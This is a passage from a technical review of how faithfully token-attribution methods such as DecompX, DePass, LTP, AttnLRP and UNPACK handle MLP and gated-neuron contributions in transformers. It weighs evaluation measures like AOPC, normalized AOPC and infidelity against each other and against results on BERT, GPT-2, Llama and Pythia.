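Even a perfect attribution doesn't always get a high AOPC. Edin and colleagues demonstrate this with two linear models that each take four inputs equal to 1 and produce an output of 1. The true contributions are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the other. Removing the inputs in the correct order gives

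$$\frac{0.4+0.7+0.9+1}{4}=0.75\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.7+0.9+1+1}{4}=0.90.$$

The second model gets a higher score only because it relies on fewer inputs. Trained classifiers vary even more. On short Yelp reviews, the best possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model.

Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any ordering of the tokens could produce:

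$$\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

(The paper's printed equation subtracts the maximum in the numerator, but the algorithm subtracts the minimum, as here.) Rescaling often changed which models scored highest, but it mostly preserved the order of attribution methods within a model, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.99.

Comparing DecompX with and without the MLP is therefore sound within each dataset, but comparing the sizes of the effects across datasets is riskier because each dataset has its own classifier. The drop of 0.133 on SST-2 doesn't necessarily mean that MLPs matter twice as much there as on HateXplain, where the drop was 0.066. The comparison with QNLI is safer, because its range of possible scores would have to be about a hundred times narrower than SST-2's for its difference of 0.001 to be equally important.

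AOPC also uses only the order of the tokens. If a method gave two words scores of 2 and 1, changing the scores to 200 and 1 would leave the AOPC unchanged. AOPC therefore can't show whether the contributions have the right size, although exact sums are a main reason to use token decomposition. A measure called infidelity does take size into account. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes it as the average squared difference between the change that the attributions predict and the model's actual change. If masking both words lowers the logit by 1 instead of the predicted 3, the squared error is 4, even if the order is correct.

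Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity and two common masking measures can disagree about which of two explanations is better. They argue that the right measure depends on what an explanation is meant to describe. This matters for token decompositions because they describe one forward pass with its attention weights held fixed, while in a masking test the model recomputes everything. A high AOPC shows that the decomposition helps to predict the effects of masking, but not that it divided each neuron's output correctly.

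### Leave-one-out scores

A simpler test would be to mask one token at a time and check whether the attributions match the resulting changes. Modarressi and colleagues object to using such leave-one-out scores as the standard for DecompX. The problem arises, for example, in a review that calls a film both "awful" and "terrible". If either word is enough for a negative prediction, masking just one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero, even though masking both may reverse the prediction.

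AOPC partly avoids this problem because it masks tokens cumulatively, so the effect appears once both words are masked. Redundancy still limits the score. Edin and colleagues compared two small models in which inputs work in pairs. The best possible AOPC was 0.60 for the model where either input in a pair was enough and 0.925 for the model where both were necessary, because removing one input from each pair brought the second model's output to zero.

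Leave-one-out scores also do poorly as attributions. In the test on Tev1-0.8B, three methods that mask groups of words consistently beat them. But masking a single token keeps the text closer to what the model saw in training, so neither measure is better in every respect.

### Small changes in maps, large changes in rankings

The masking results seem to conflict with the single-layer maps of Kobayashi and colleagues, in which the residual connection and normalization offset much of the MLP's effect. Both findings can be correct, for several possible reasons.

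Small changes may compound over layers. If each of BERT-base's 12 MLPs raised one token's contribution by 5% relative to another's, the ratio between them would grow by about 80% by the last layer, since $1.05^{12}\approx1.80$. Growth this large requires the changes to go mostly in the same direction. If their directions were random, the ratio would typically change by less than 20%.

GlobEnc multiplies the maps of all layers, so changes in length can accumulate, but adding the MLP raised its AOPC by at most 0.035. This suggests that accumulation of this kind is not the full explanation. The evidence is weak, though, because the lack of signs may have limited how much any improvement could show.

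Direction may matter more. Suppose the class score is the second entry of a vector, and compare two tokens' contributions before the MLP and after the residual connection that follows it, ignoring normalization:

| | Before | After | Length | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | $(4,\,0.2)$ | $(4,\,1.2)$ | 4.00 to 4.18 | 0.2 to 1.2 |
| Token 2 | $(3,\,0.3)$ | $(3,\,-0.2)$ | 3.01 to 3.01 | 0.3 to $-0.2$ |

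The lengths hardly change, so a contribution map would show almost no effect. But token 1 now contributes more to the class score than token 2, which now counts against the class. An MLP could therefore have a large effect on a masking test without changing how the map ranks the tokens.

The two studies also measured different things. The change score for maps counts every pair of positions equally, whereas a BERT classifier uses only the [CLS] position after the last layer, so a large change there could disappear in the average. In BERT-base, the residual connection diluted the MLP's output less in layers 10 and 11, close to the classifier's input. Kobayashi and colleagues also studied models trained to predict words, while the masking tests used classifiers, and fine-tuning may change what the MLPs contribute.

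These explanations remain hypotheses because neither study measured how MLPs change token contributions along the direction the classifier uses. Measuring this layer by layer would show whether the changes are large, whether they accumulate, and whether they are smaller on QNLI. Restoring the MLP contributions one layer at a time in the DecompX ablation would show which layers account for the gain in AOPC.

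## Tests on generative language models

In the classifier tests, including the MLPs improved DecompX's token rankings on three of four datasets. Researchers have since run similar tests on language models, removing parts of a prompt or of the model and measuring the effect on the predicted next token. Most of these tests compare complete methods that differ in several respects, so they can't isolate the effect of the MLP rule. Two comparisons change only the MLP rule, and the results differed clearly in both.

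### Three MLP rules on Llama-2-7B

Hong and colleagues ran DePass on Llama-2-7B with three rules for dividing a neuron's output and left the rest of the method unchanged. They used Known 1000, a set of factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by". For each prompt they ranked the tokens by their contribution to the correct answer, removed some of them and ran the model on the remaining text. If the answer's probability went from $p$ to $p'$, the relative change is

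$$\Delta p=\left|\frac{p-p'}{p}\right|.$$

The average changes were:

| Tokens removed | Softmax | Shifted linear | Linear-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 80.8% | 64.8% | 59.4% |
| Top 20% | 87.1% | 73.6% | 66.8% |
| Top 50% | 98.2% | 96.6% | 92.4% |
| Bottom 50% | 81.6% | 87.7% | 92.3% |
| Bottom 10% | 43.5% | 54.9% | 71.6% |

Removing top-ranked tokens should change the probability a lot, and removing bottom-ranked tokens should change it little. Softmax did best on both counts.

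The linear-weighted rule is probably the proportional rule. Hong and colleagues describe it as a linear decomposition of each part's contribution to the original activation value, which fits $\theta a_k$, but they give no formula. Llama-2's MLPs are gated, so the shares behind the 59.4% could be based on either the gate inputs or the content inputs.

With the linear-weighted rule, removing the bottom 10% of tokens changed the probability more than removing the top 10%. In a ten-token prompt, 10% is a single token, so the lowest-ranked token often mattered more than the highest-ranked one. The rule may give strongly negative scores to tokens that the model needs, or those tokens may in fact oppose the answer, so that removing them raises its probability. The measure can't distinguish the two cases because it takes the absolute value of the change. A rise from 0.1 to 0.3 counts as 200%, so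 a few such prompts could dominate the average. This problem affects the results for top-ranked tokens less, since a fall can't exceed 100%.

The comparison covers one model and one dataset of short prompts, Known 1000. Hong and colleagues also used this dataset in their main tests, so they had no separate data for choosing the rule. Softmax may work less well on longer texts, where it assigns shares to many tokens that contributed nothing.

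### Crediting the gate, the attention weights or both

The second isolated comparison concerns gated neurons. Jantsch and colleagues divide a neuron's credit between its gate and content branches with adjustable weights. They tested how these weights affect token rankings in Llama-3.1-8B, using movie reviews from the IMDb dataset. First they replaced the vectors of the top-ranked tokens with zeros and measured how much of the answer's probability remained. Then they kept the top-ranked tokens and zeroed the others. The score is the average probability in the second test minus the average in the first, as a percentage of the original probability, so higher is better.

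With the attention settings unchanged, the score varied with the weight on the content branch:

| Weight on content | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 32.42 | 38.06 | 38.88 | 38.26 | 36.93 | 29.56 | 26.15 |

A weight of 1, which holds the gate fixed, gave the lowest score, and dividing the credit about equally gave the highest. The exact position of the peak means little, because the same balanced setting scored only 30.17 in the main comparison on this model and dataset, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. Jantsch and colleagues also report results from a single run.

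They varied the credit for attention weights in the same way. Four of their settings show how the two choices interact:

| | Attention weights held fixed | Attention weights get half the credit |
|---|---|---|
| **Gate held fixed** | 27.44 | 26.15 |
| **Gate gets half the credit** | 28.37 | 38.26 |

Crediting only the gate or only the attention weights made almost no difference, but crediting both raised the score by about 11 points. If this result generalizes, a method like DecompX, which keeps attention weights fixed, would gain little from a better rule for gated neurons alone. The evidence comes from a single dataset, and sentiment in a review depends on many scattered words, so results could differ on factual prompts.

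The MLP rule had a larger effect when Jantsch and colleagues ranked attention heads and neurons instead of tokens. Here they used sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Alice". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. The score was 153 with 90% of the credit on the gate branch, 88 with equal division and 45 with the gate held fixed. (Scores can exceed 100 because leaving out components that oppose the answer can raise its probability above the original.)

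### Comparisons between whole methods

In their main tests, Hong and colleagues compared DePass with gradient-based and attention-based methods on Known 1000 and IOI sentences. On Llama-2-13B, removing the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered the answer's probability more than removing those chosen by the other methods. When they kept only the top-ranked tokens, the methods performed about equally well, with attention-based methods slightly ahead. They also ran these tests on smaller Llama and Qwen models. They did not include other methods that carry contributions through the MLPs in the same way, such as DecompX or AttnLRP.

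Jantsch and colleagues compared DePass with their own method, Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP). On Llama-3.1-8B the scores were:

| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | $-15.84$ |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

LTP scored highest on all three datasets. Across five models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, it beat DePass in ten of eleven comparisons. The exception was Known 1000 on Qwen3-4B, where DePass scored 20.50 and LTP 15.83. However, average attention, which involves no decomposition, came within 2.4 points of LTP on SQuAD. SQuAD answers are short spans copied from a passage, so attention from the last position may be enough to find them.

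DePass did worse than a random order on IMDb. Softmax shares could be responsible, because they hide opposition between words, and reviews often contain evidence for both labels. Text length is a less likely cause, since DePass did much better on the passages in SQuAD. But LTP and DePass treat both attention and MLPs differently, so comparing them can't show whether softmax shares are the cause. Running DePass on IMDb with a different MLP rule would test this directly.

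The two papers also remove tokens differently. Hong and colleagues delete them and run the shortened prompt, while Jantsch and colleagues set the tokens' vectors to zero and keep their positions. As in the classifier tests, both methods produce unusual inputs, though the inputs differ between the two.

### Tracing misleading information

DePass can also trace a direction in the model's hidden vectors, instead of an answer, back to input tokens. Hong and colleagues used this to find misleading words in a prompt. Placing a false statement before each CounterFact question lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 57.5% to 10.2%. The researchers trained a linear classifier to recognize untruthful content from hidden vectors. An earlier method, TACS, removes the tokens whose own vectors this classifier flags. DePass instead traces the flagged signal back to the tokens it came from and removes as many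 of those as TACS would remove.

Accuracy rose to 25.7% with TACS and 43.1% with DePass. Across six models and two datasets, DePass did better in ten of twelve cases, while TACS did better for both Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The results suggest that a flagged vector often carries information from another position, so tracing that information to its source is useful. They don't show how much of the benefit depends on tracing through the MLPs, because TACS doesn't trace contributions through any component.

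### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues avoided masking by using a task in which grammar suggests the right answer. They took about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences in which a noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and its verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". They attributed the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms, then checked whether the subject ranked among the top two tokens. They used only sentences the model got right.

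The table gives the share of sentences in which the subject ranked first or second:

| Model | ALTI-Logit | Relevance propagation | AttnLRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | not tested | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.080 |
| BERT-large | not tested | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.867 | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.277 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.241 |
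| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.614 | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.241 |

ALTI-Logit did best on both GPT-2 models, although it is the only one of the three methods that does not divide MLP outputs. This suggests that dividing them is not essential for this task, at least on those models. Relevance propagation was slightly ahead on GPT-2 by another measure, the share of positive credit that falls on the subject. On Llama, AttnLRP was clearly better than ALTI-Logit.

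These results don't measure the value of including MLPs, because ALTI-Logit also combines layers differently, multiplying contribution maps instead of carrying whole vectors. The task may also depend little on MLPs, since the model mainly has to move the subject's grammatical number to the verb's position, which attention can do.

The comparison between relevance propagation and AttnLRP is easier to interpret. On BERT and GPT-2, whose MLPs are ungated, the methods differ only in whether attention weights receive credit. Giving them credit helped on BERT but hurt on GPT-2. AttnLRP's lead on Llama could come from attention, the gates or both, and the IMDb results above suggest the combination may matter. Arras and colleagues say they can't yet explain the differences between model families.

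The grammatical subject is also an imperfect guide to which words the model used. A model may respond to the intervening noun even when it chooses the right verb, and an accurate attribution would then give that noun substantial positive or negative credit. The scores are also sensitive to labeling errors. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence, whether or not it belonged to the verb. By one ranking measure, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small with those labels and 0.81 after Arras and colleagues corrected them.

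### Combining attention and MLP attributions

Whole-model methods depend on attributions for separate steps still making sense when chained together. *LIG* tests this within single layers. Its experiments use BERT-base, which is not a generative model, but the question applies to any transformer.

The method uses integrated gradients to find each input token's share of each attention head's output, $a_{ijh}$. A second application finds each head's share of the layer's output, $m_{hj}$. This step covers everything after the heads, including the residual connection and normalization as well as the MLP. The chained share of token $i$ in output $j$ is

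$$\hat c_{ij}=\sum_h a_{ijh}\,m_{hj}.$$

A third application treats the layer as one function and computes its own set of shares $c_{ij}$. Both sets sum to one for each output token. The test measures the distance between the two sets on 1,700 newspaper sentences.

The smallest average distance was 0.214, about the same as the 0.21 produced by moving 15 percentage points of credit from one token to another. But this result used the output token's own starting vector as the baseline for every input, so the token's contribution to itself was zero in both calculations. The agreement therefore covers only contributions from other tokens. With an all-zero baseline for the whole layer, where a token's contribution to itself is counted, the smallest distance was 0.769, equivalent to moving about 54 points.

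The residual connection probably explains much of this gap. The chained calculation includes only routes through attention heads and holds the residual vector fixed, while the whole-layer calculation also includes the residual route. Earlier measurements by Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the residual route is larger than the attention route in BERT-base. DecompX and DePass both include the residual route.

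The experiments also compared two baselines for the second step, an all-zero vector and the head output at the start of the attention path. Switching between them changed the distance by only about 0.001, while the choice of attention baseline had a much larger effect. This comparison does little to test MLP rules, because both versions use integrated gradients to divide the layer's output among heads.

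### How UNPACK passes credit through neurons

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) introduce UNPACK in *Every Component Is a Lookup* and test it on GPT-2 and Pythia, whose MLPs are ungated. UNPACK works backward from a logit, dividing it among the components that wrote to the final vector (attention heads, MLPs and token embeddings). It then divides each component's credit among earlier components until all of it reaches the embeddings.

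Suppose an MLP has received credit $I$. Neuron $j$ has output $h_j$, incoming weights $w_j$ and outgoing weights $u_j$, and $c_k$ is component $k$'s part of the MLP's normalized input. UNPACK makes two divisions:

$$I_j=I\,\frac{h_j\,(u_j\cdot d)}{D_1},\qquad I_{j\leftarrow k}=I_j\,\frac{c_kw_j}{D_2}.$$

The first divides the MLP's credit among its neurons according to how far each pushes the output in a direction $d$. The second divides each neuron's credit among the earlier components in proportion to what each supplied to the neuron's pre-activation. If $D_2$ were the plain sum of those amounts, the second division would be the proportional rule applied to components instead of tokens.

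UNPACK instead puts a floor under both denominators. For amounts $r_i$, it uses

$$D=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)\max\Big(\Big|\sum_i r_i\Big|,\;0.8\sum_i|r_i|\Big).$$

The earlier ReLU neuron receives 3 and $-2$, which sum to 1. Their absolute values total 5, so the floor raises the denominator from 1 to 4. If the neuron's credit is 1, the inputs get 0.75 and $-0.5$ instead of 3 and $-2$. This prevents very large opposing credits, but the credits now total only 0.25, so UNPACK loses three-quarters of the neuron's credit. The floor takes effect whenever the opposing inputs exceed one-ninth of the supporting ones. This is likely to be common, so the method loses completeness in ordinary cases as well as extreme ones. Chen and colleagues report token scores as percentages of the total positive credit, which hides the loss.

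The direction $d$ is another departure from relevance propagation. For a component that affects the logit directly, $d$ points toward the target token. Deeper in the network, the published equation uses the component's own output. Suppose an MLP outputs $(3,1)$, with $(3,0)$ from one neuron and $(0,1)$ from another, and the next component reads only the second entry. UNPACK gives the first neuron 90% of the credit, because it contributes most to the output. Relevance propagation would give all the credit to the second neuron. (The paper's pseudocode passes down the output of the later component instead, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the public code.)

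At an attention head, UNPACK divides the credit equally among the query, key and value branches. Like LTP, it therefore gives credit for influence on attention.

Chen and colleagues tested the floor on 15 short prompts. Without it, the token rankings were no better than chance, while every floor of 0.2 or more gave useful rankings on all 15. This result isn't evidence against the proportional rule in DecompX, because the floor applies to attention as well as MLPs. At a neuron without a bias, the credit shrinks along with the pre-activation, so dividing by a small pre-activation does little harm. The same isn't true of attention scores, because a head can give a large weight to a position whose score is close to zero. The attention branches therefore seem the more likely source of the instability, although dropping the MLP biases could contribute.

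### Three checks on UNPACK

Chen and colleagues first checked whether components that supply large inputs to later components also matter to them. They measured the size of these inputs with an interaction score. For MLPs, the score is the length of the component's part of the pre-activations, $\lVert c_kW_1\rVert$, summed over later MLPs and positions. For attention, it measures how much the component makes the attention scores vary across positions. They then removed each component's vector from the input of all later MLPs, or of all later attention layers, and measured the damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text.

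The table gives the average rank correlation between score and damage within a layer:

| Pythia model | Attention | MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 410M | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 1.4B | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 2.8B | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 6.9B | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The relationship holds across a 40-fold range of model sizes. But each within-layer correlation is calculated from five components, which Chen and colleagues chose to cover the range of scores, and a random selection might give weaker correlations. The check also uses only the inputs to the neurons, so it doesn't test how UNPACK divides a neuron's output.

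The second check compared UNPACK's routes with circuits that other researchers had identified in GPT-2 small using path patching, which replaces one connection's activity with its value on a different prompt and measures the effect. In the IOI circuit, some heads detect that "Bob" has already appeared, others use this signal to suppress "Bob", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. Over 100 prompts, UNPACK found the expected type of head in at least 95% of cases, with a median rank of 3 or better among heads above the first layer. It also identified the right branch, ranking the suppressing heads first among inputs to the copying heads' queries but tenth among inputs to their keys.

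All of these connections run between attention heads, so they provide little evidence about how credit passes through neurons. A more informative circuit handles prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. Path patching had shown that the late MLPs depend on one another. UNPACK ranked MLP 8 first among all inputs to MLP 9, but only 39th among inputs to MLP 11.

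The same circuit includes six heads that feed MLP 8, and the best of them ranked second out of 60 components above the first layer. The best of six randomly chosen components would rank about 9th on average, so the result is better than chance, though less impressive than the rank alone suggests. Others of the six heads ranked 17th, 18th and 31st.

The third check tests token scores on 300 sentences with GPT-2 small. Chen and colleagues zeroed the token vectors one after another, once from the highest-ranked token down and once from the lowest-ranked up. They measured the area between the two probability curves, which is larger for a better ranking:

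| Method | Area | Sentences with a positive area |
|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| Relevance propagation, attention fixed | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random order | $-0.001$ | 49% |

Information Flow Routes, a method from 2024, gives a token the same score whatever the target word is, and its scores are never negative. It did almost as well as UNPACK, so doing well on the test seems to depend more on finding generally important tokens than on finding those that support a particular prediction.

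The results also depended heavily on the choice of target. GPT-2's raw logits are typically around $-100$, and explaining one mostly means explaining an offset shared by the whole vocabulary. With raw logits, AttnLRP ranked tokens successfully on only 6% of examples. Subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, raised this to the 99% in the table. An attribution method may therefore score poorly on GPT-2 because of the choice of target rather than how the method handles MLPs.

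### Contribution and causal effect

UNPACK gave high credit to components in layer 0, the first layer, on every prompt. To test whether this credit was related to the IOI task, Chen and colleagues made control prompts in which no name repeats, so there is no name to suppress. In the known circuit, a layer 3 head that detects repeated names supplied 4.4% of the credit entering the suppressing heads on IOI prompts, but only 0.2% on the controls. The share from a similar layer 0 head in the circuit rose from 10.8% on IOI prompts to 14.7% on the controls.

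Among the components that path patching had identified, those in layers 2 to 6 appeared in the relevant routes 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the controls. The frequency of other components fell by at most 19 points, and that of layer-0 components hardly changed. Chen and colleagues compare the layer-0 components to a bias, which contributes the same amount whatever the task.

Layer-0 components may still have causal effects. Suppose component A contributes 5 to a logit on every prompt, while component B contributes 2 on task prompts and nothing on controls. On a task prompt, replacing A's output with its value on a control prompt leaves the logit unchanged, but deleting it lowers the logit by 5. For B, either change lowers the logit by 2. Path patching measures the effect of replacement, which is specific to the task. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, removing early-layer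 components caused most of the damage through the MLPs. The layer-0 components may be essential to the model without distinguishing one task from another.

A component's contribution can agree well with its causal effect when that effect is substantial and task-specific. Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP's scores for all 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B with the results of activation patching, which overwrites a head's output and measures the change. The correlation was 0.80 on 200 IOI prompts, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation was 0.91 among heads with a clear causal effect but only 0.39 over all heads, because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was largely noise.

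Control prompts can also change how a token's score should be interpreted. On IOI prompts, UNPACK gave the second "Bob" a score of $+7.3$ for the answer "Bob", as a percentage of all positive credit. On the controls, a name in the same position scored $+23.9$ for predicting itself and $+8.7$ for predicting an unrelated name. The repeated name therefore contributed less to its own prediction than expected from its position alone, which fits the suppression in the known circuit. Without the controls, its positive score would suggest that the word supports the answer.

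Relevance propagation with attention weights held fixed detected less of this suppression than AttnLRP or UNPACK. Its score for predicting the same name fell from 73.9 on the controls to 26.2 on IOI prompts, which is 67% of the way to the score for an unrelated name. The AttnLRP score fell 89% of the way, and the UNPACK score fell slightly below the unrelated name's score. GPT-2's MLPs are ungated, so the difference between the two relevance methods comes from attention. The second "Bob" acts partly by changing which name the copying heads attend to, and holding attention weights fixed leaves out this effect.
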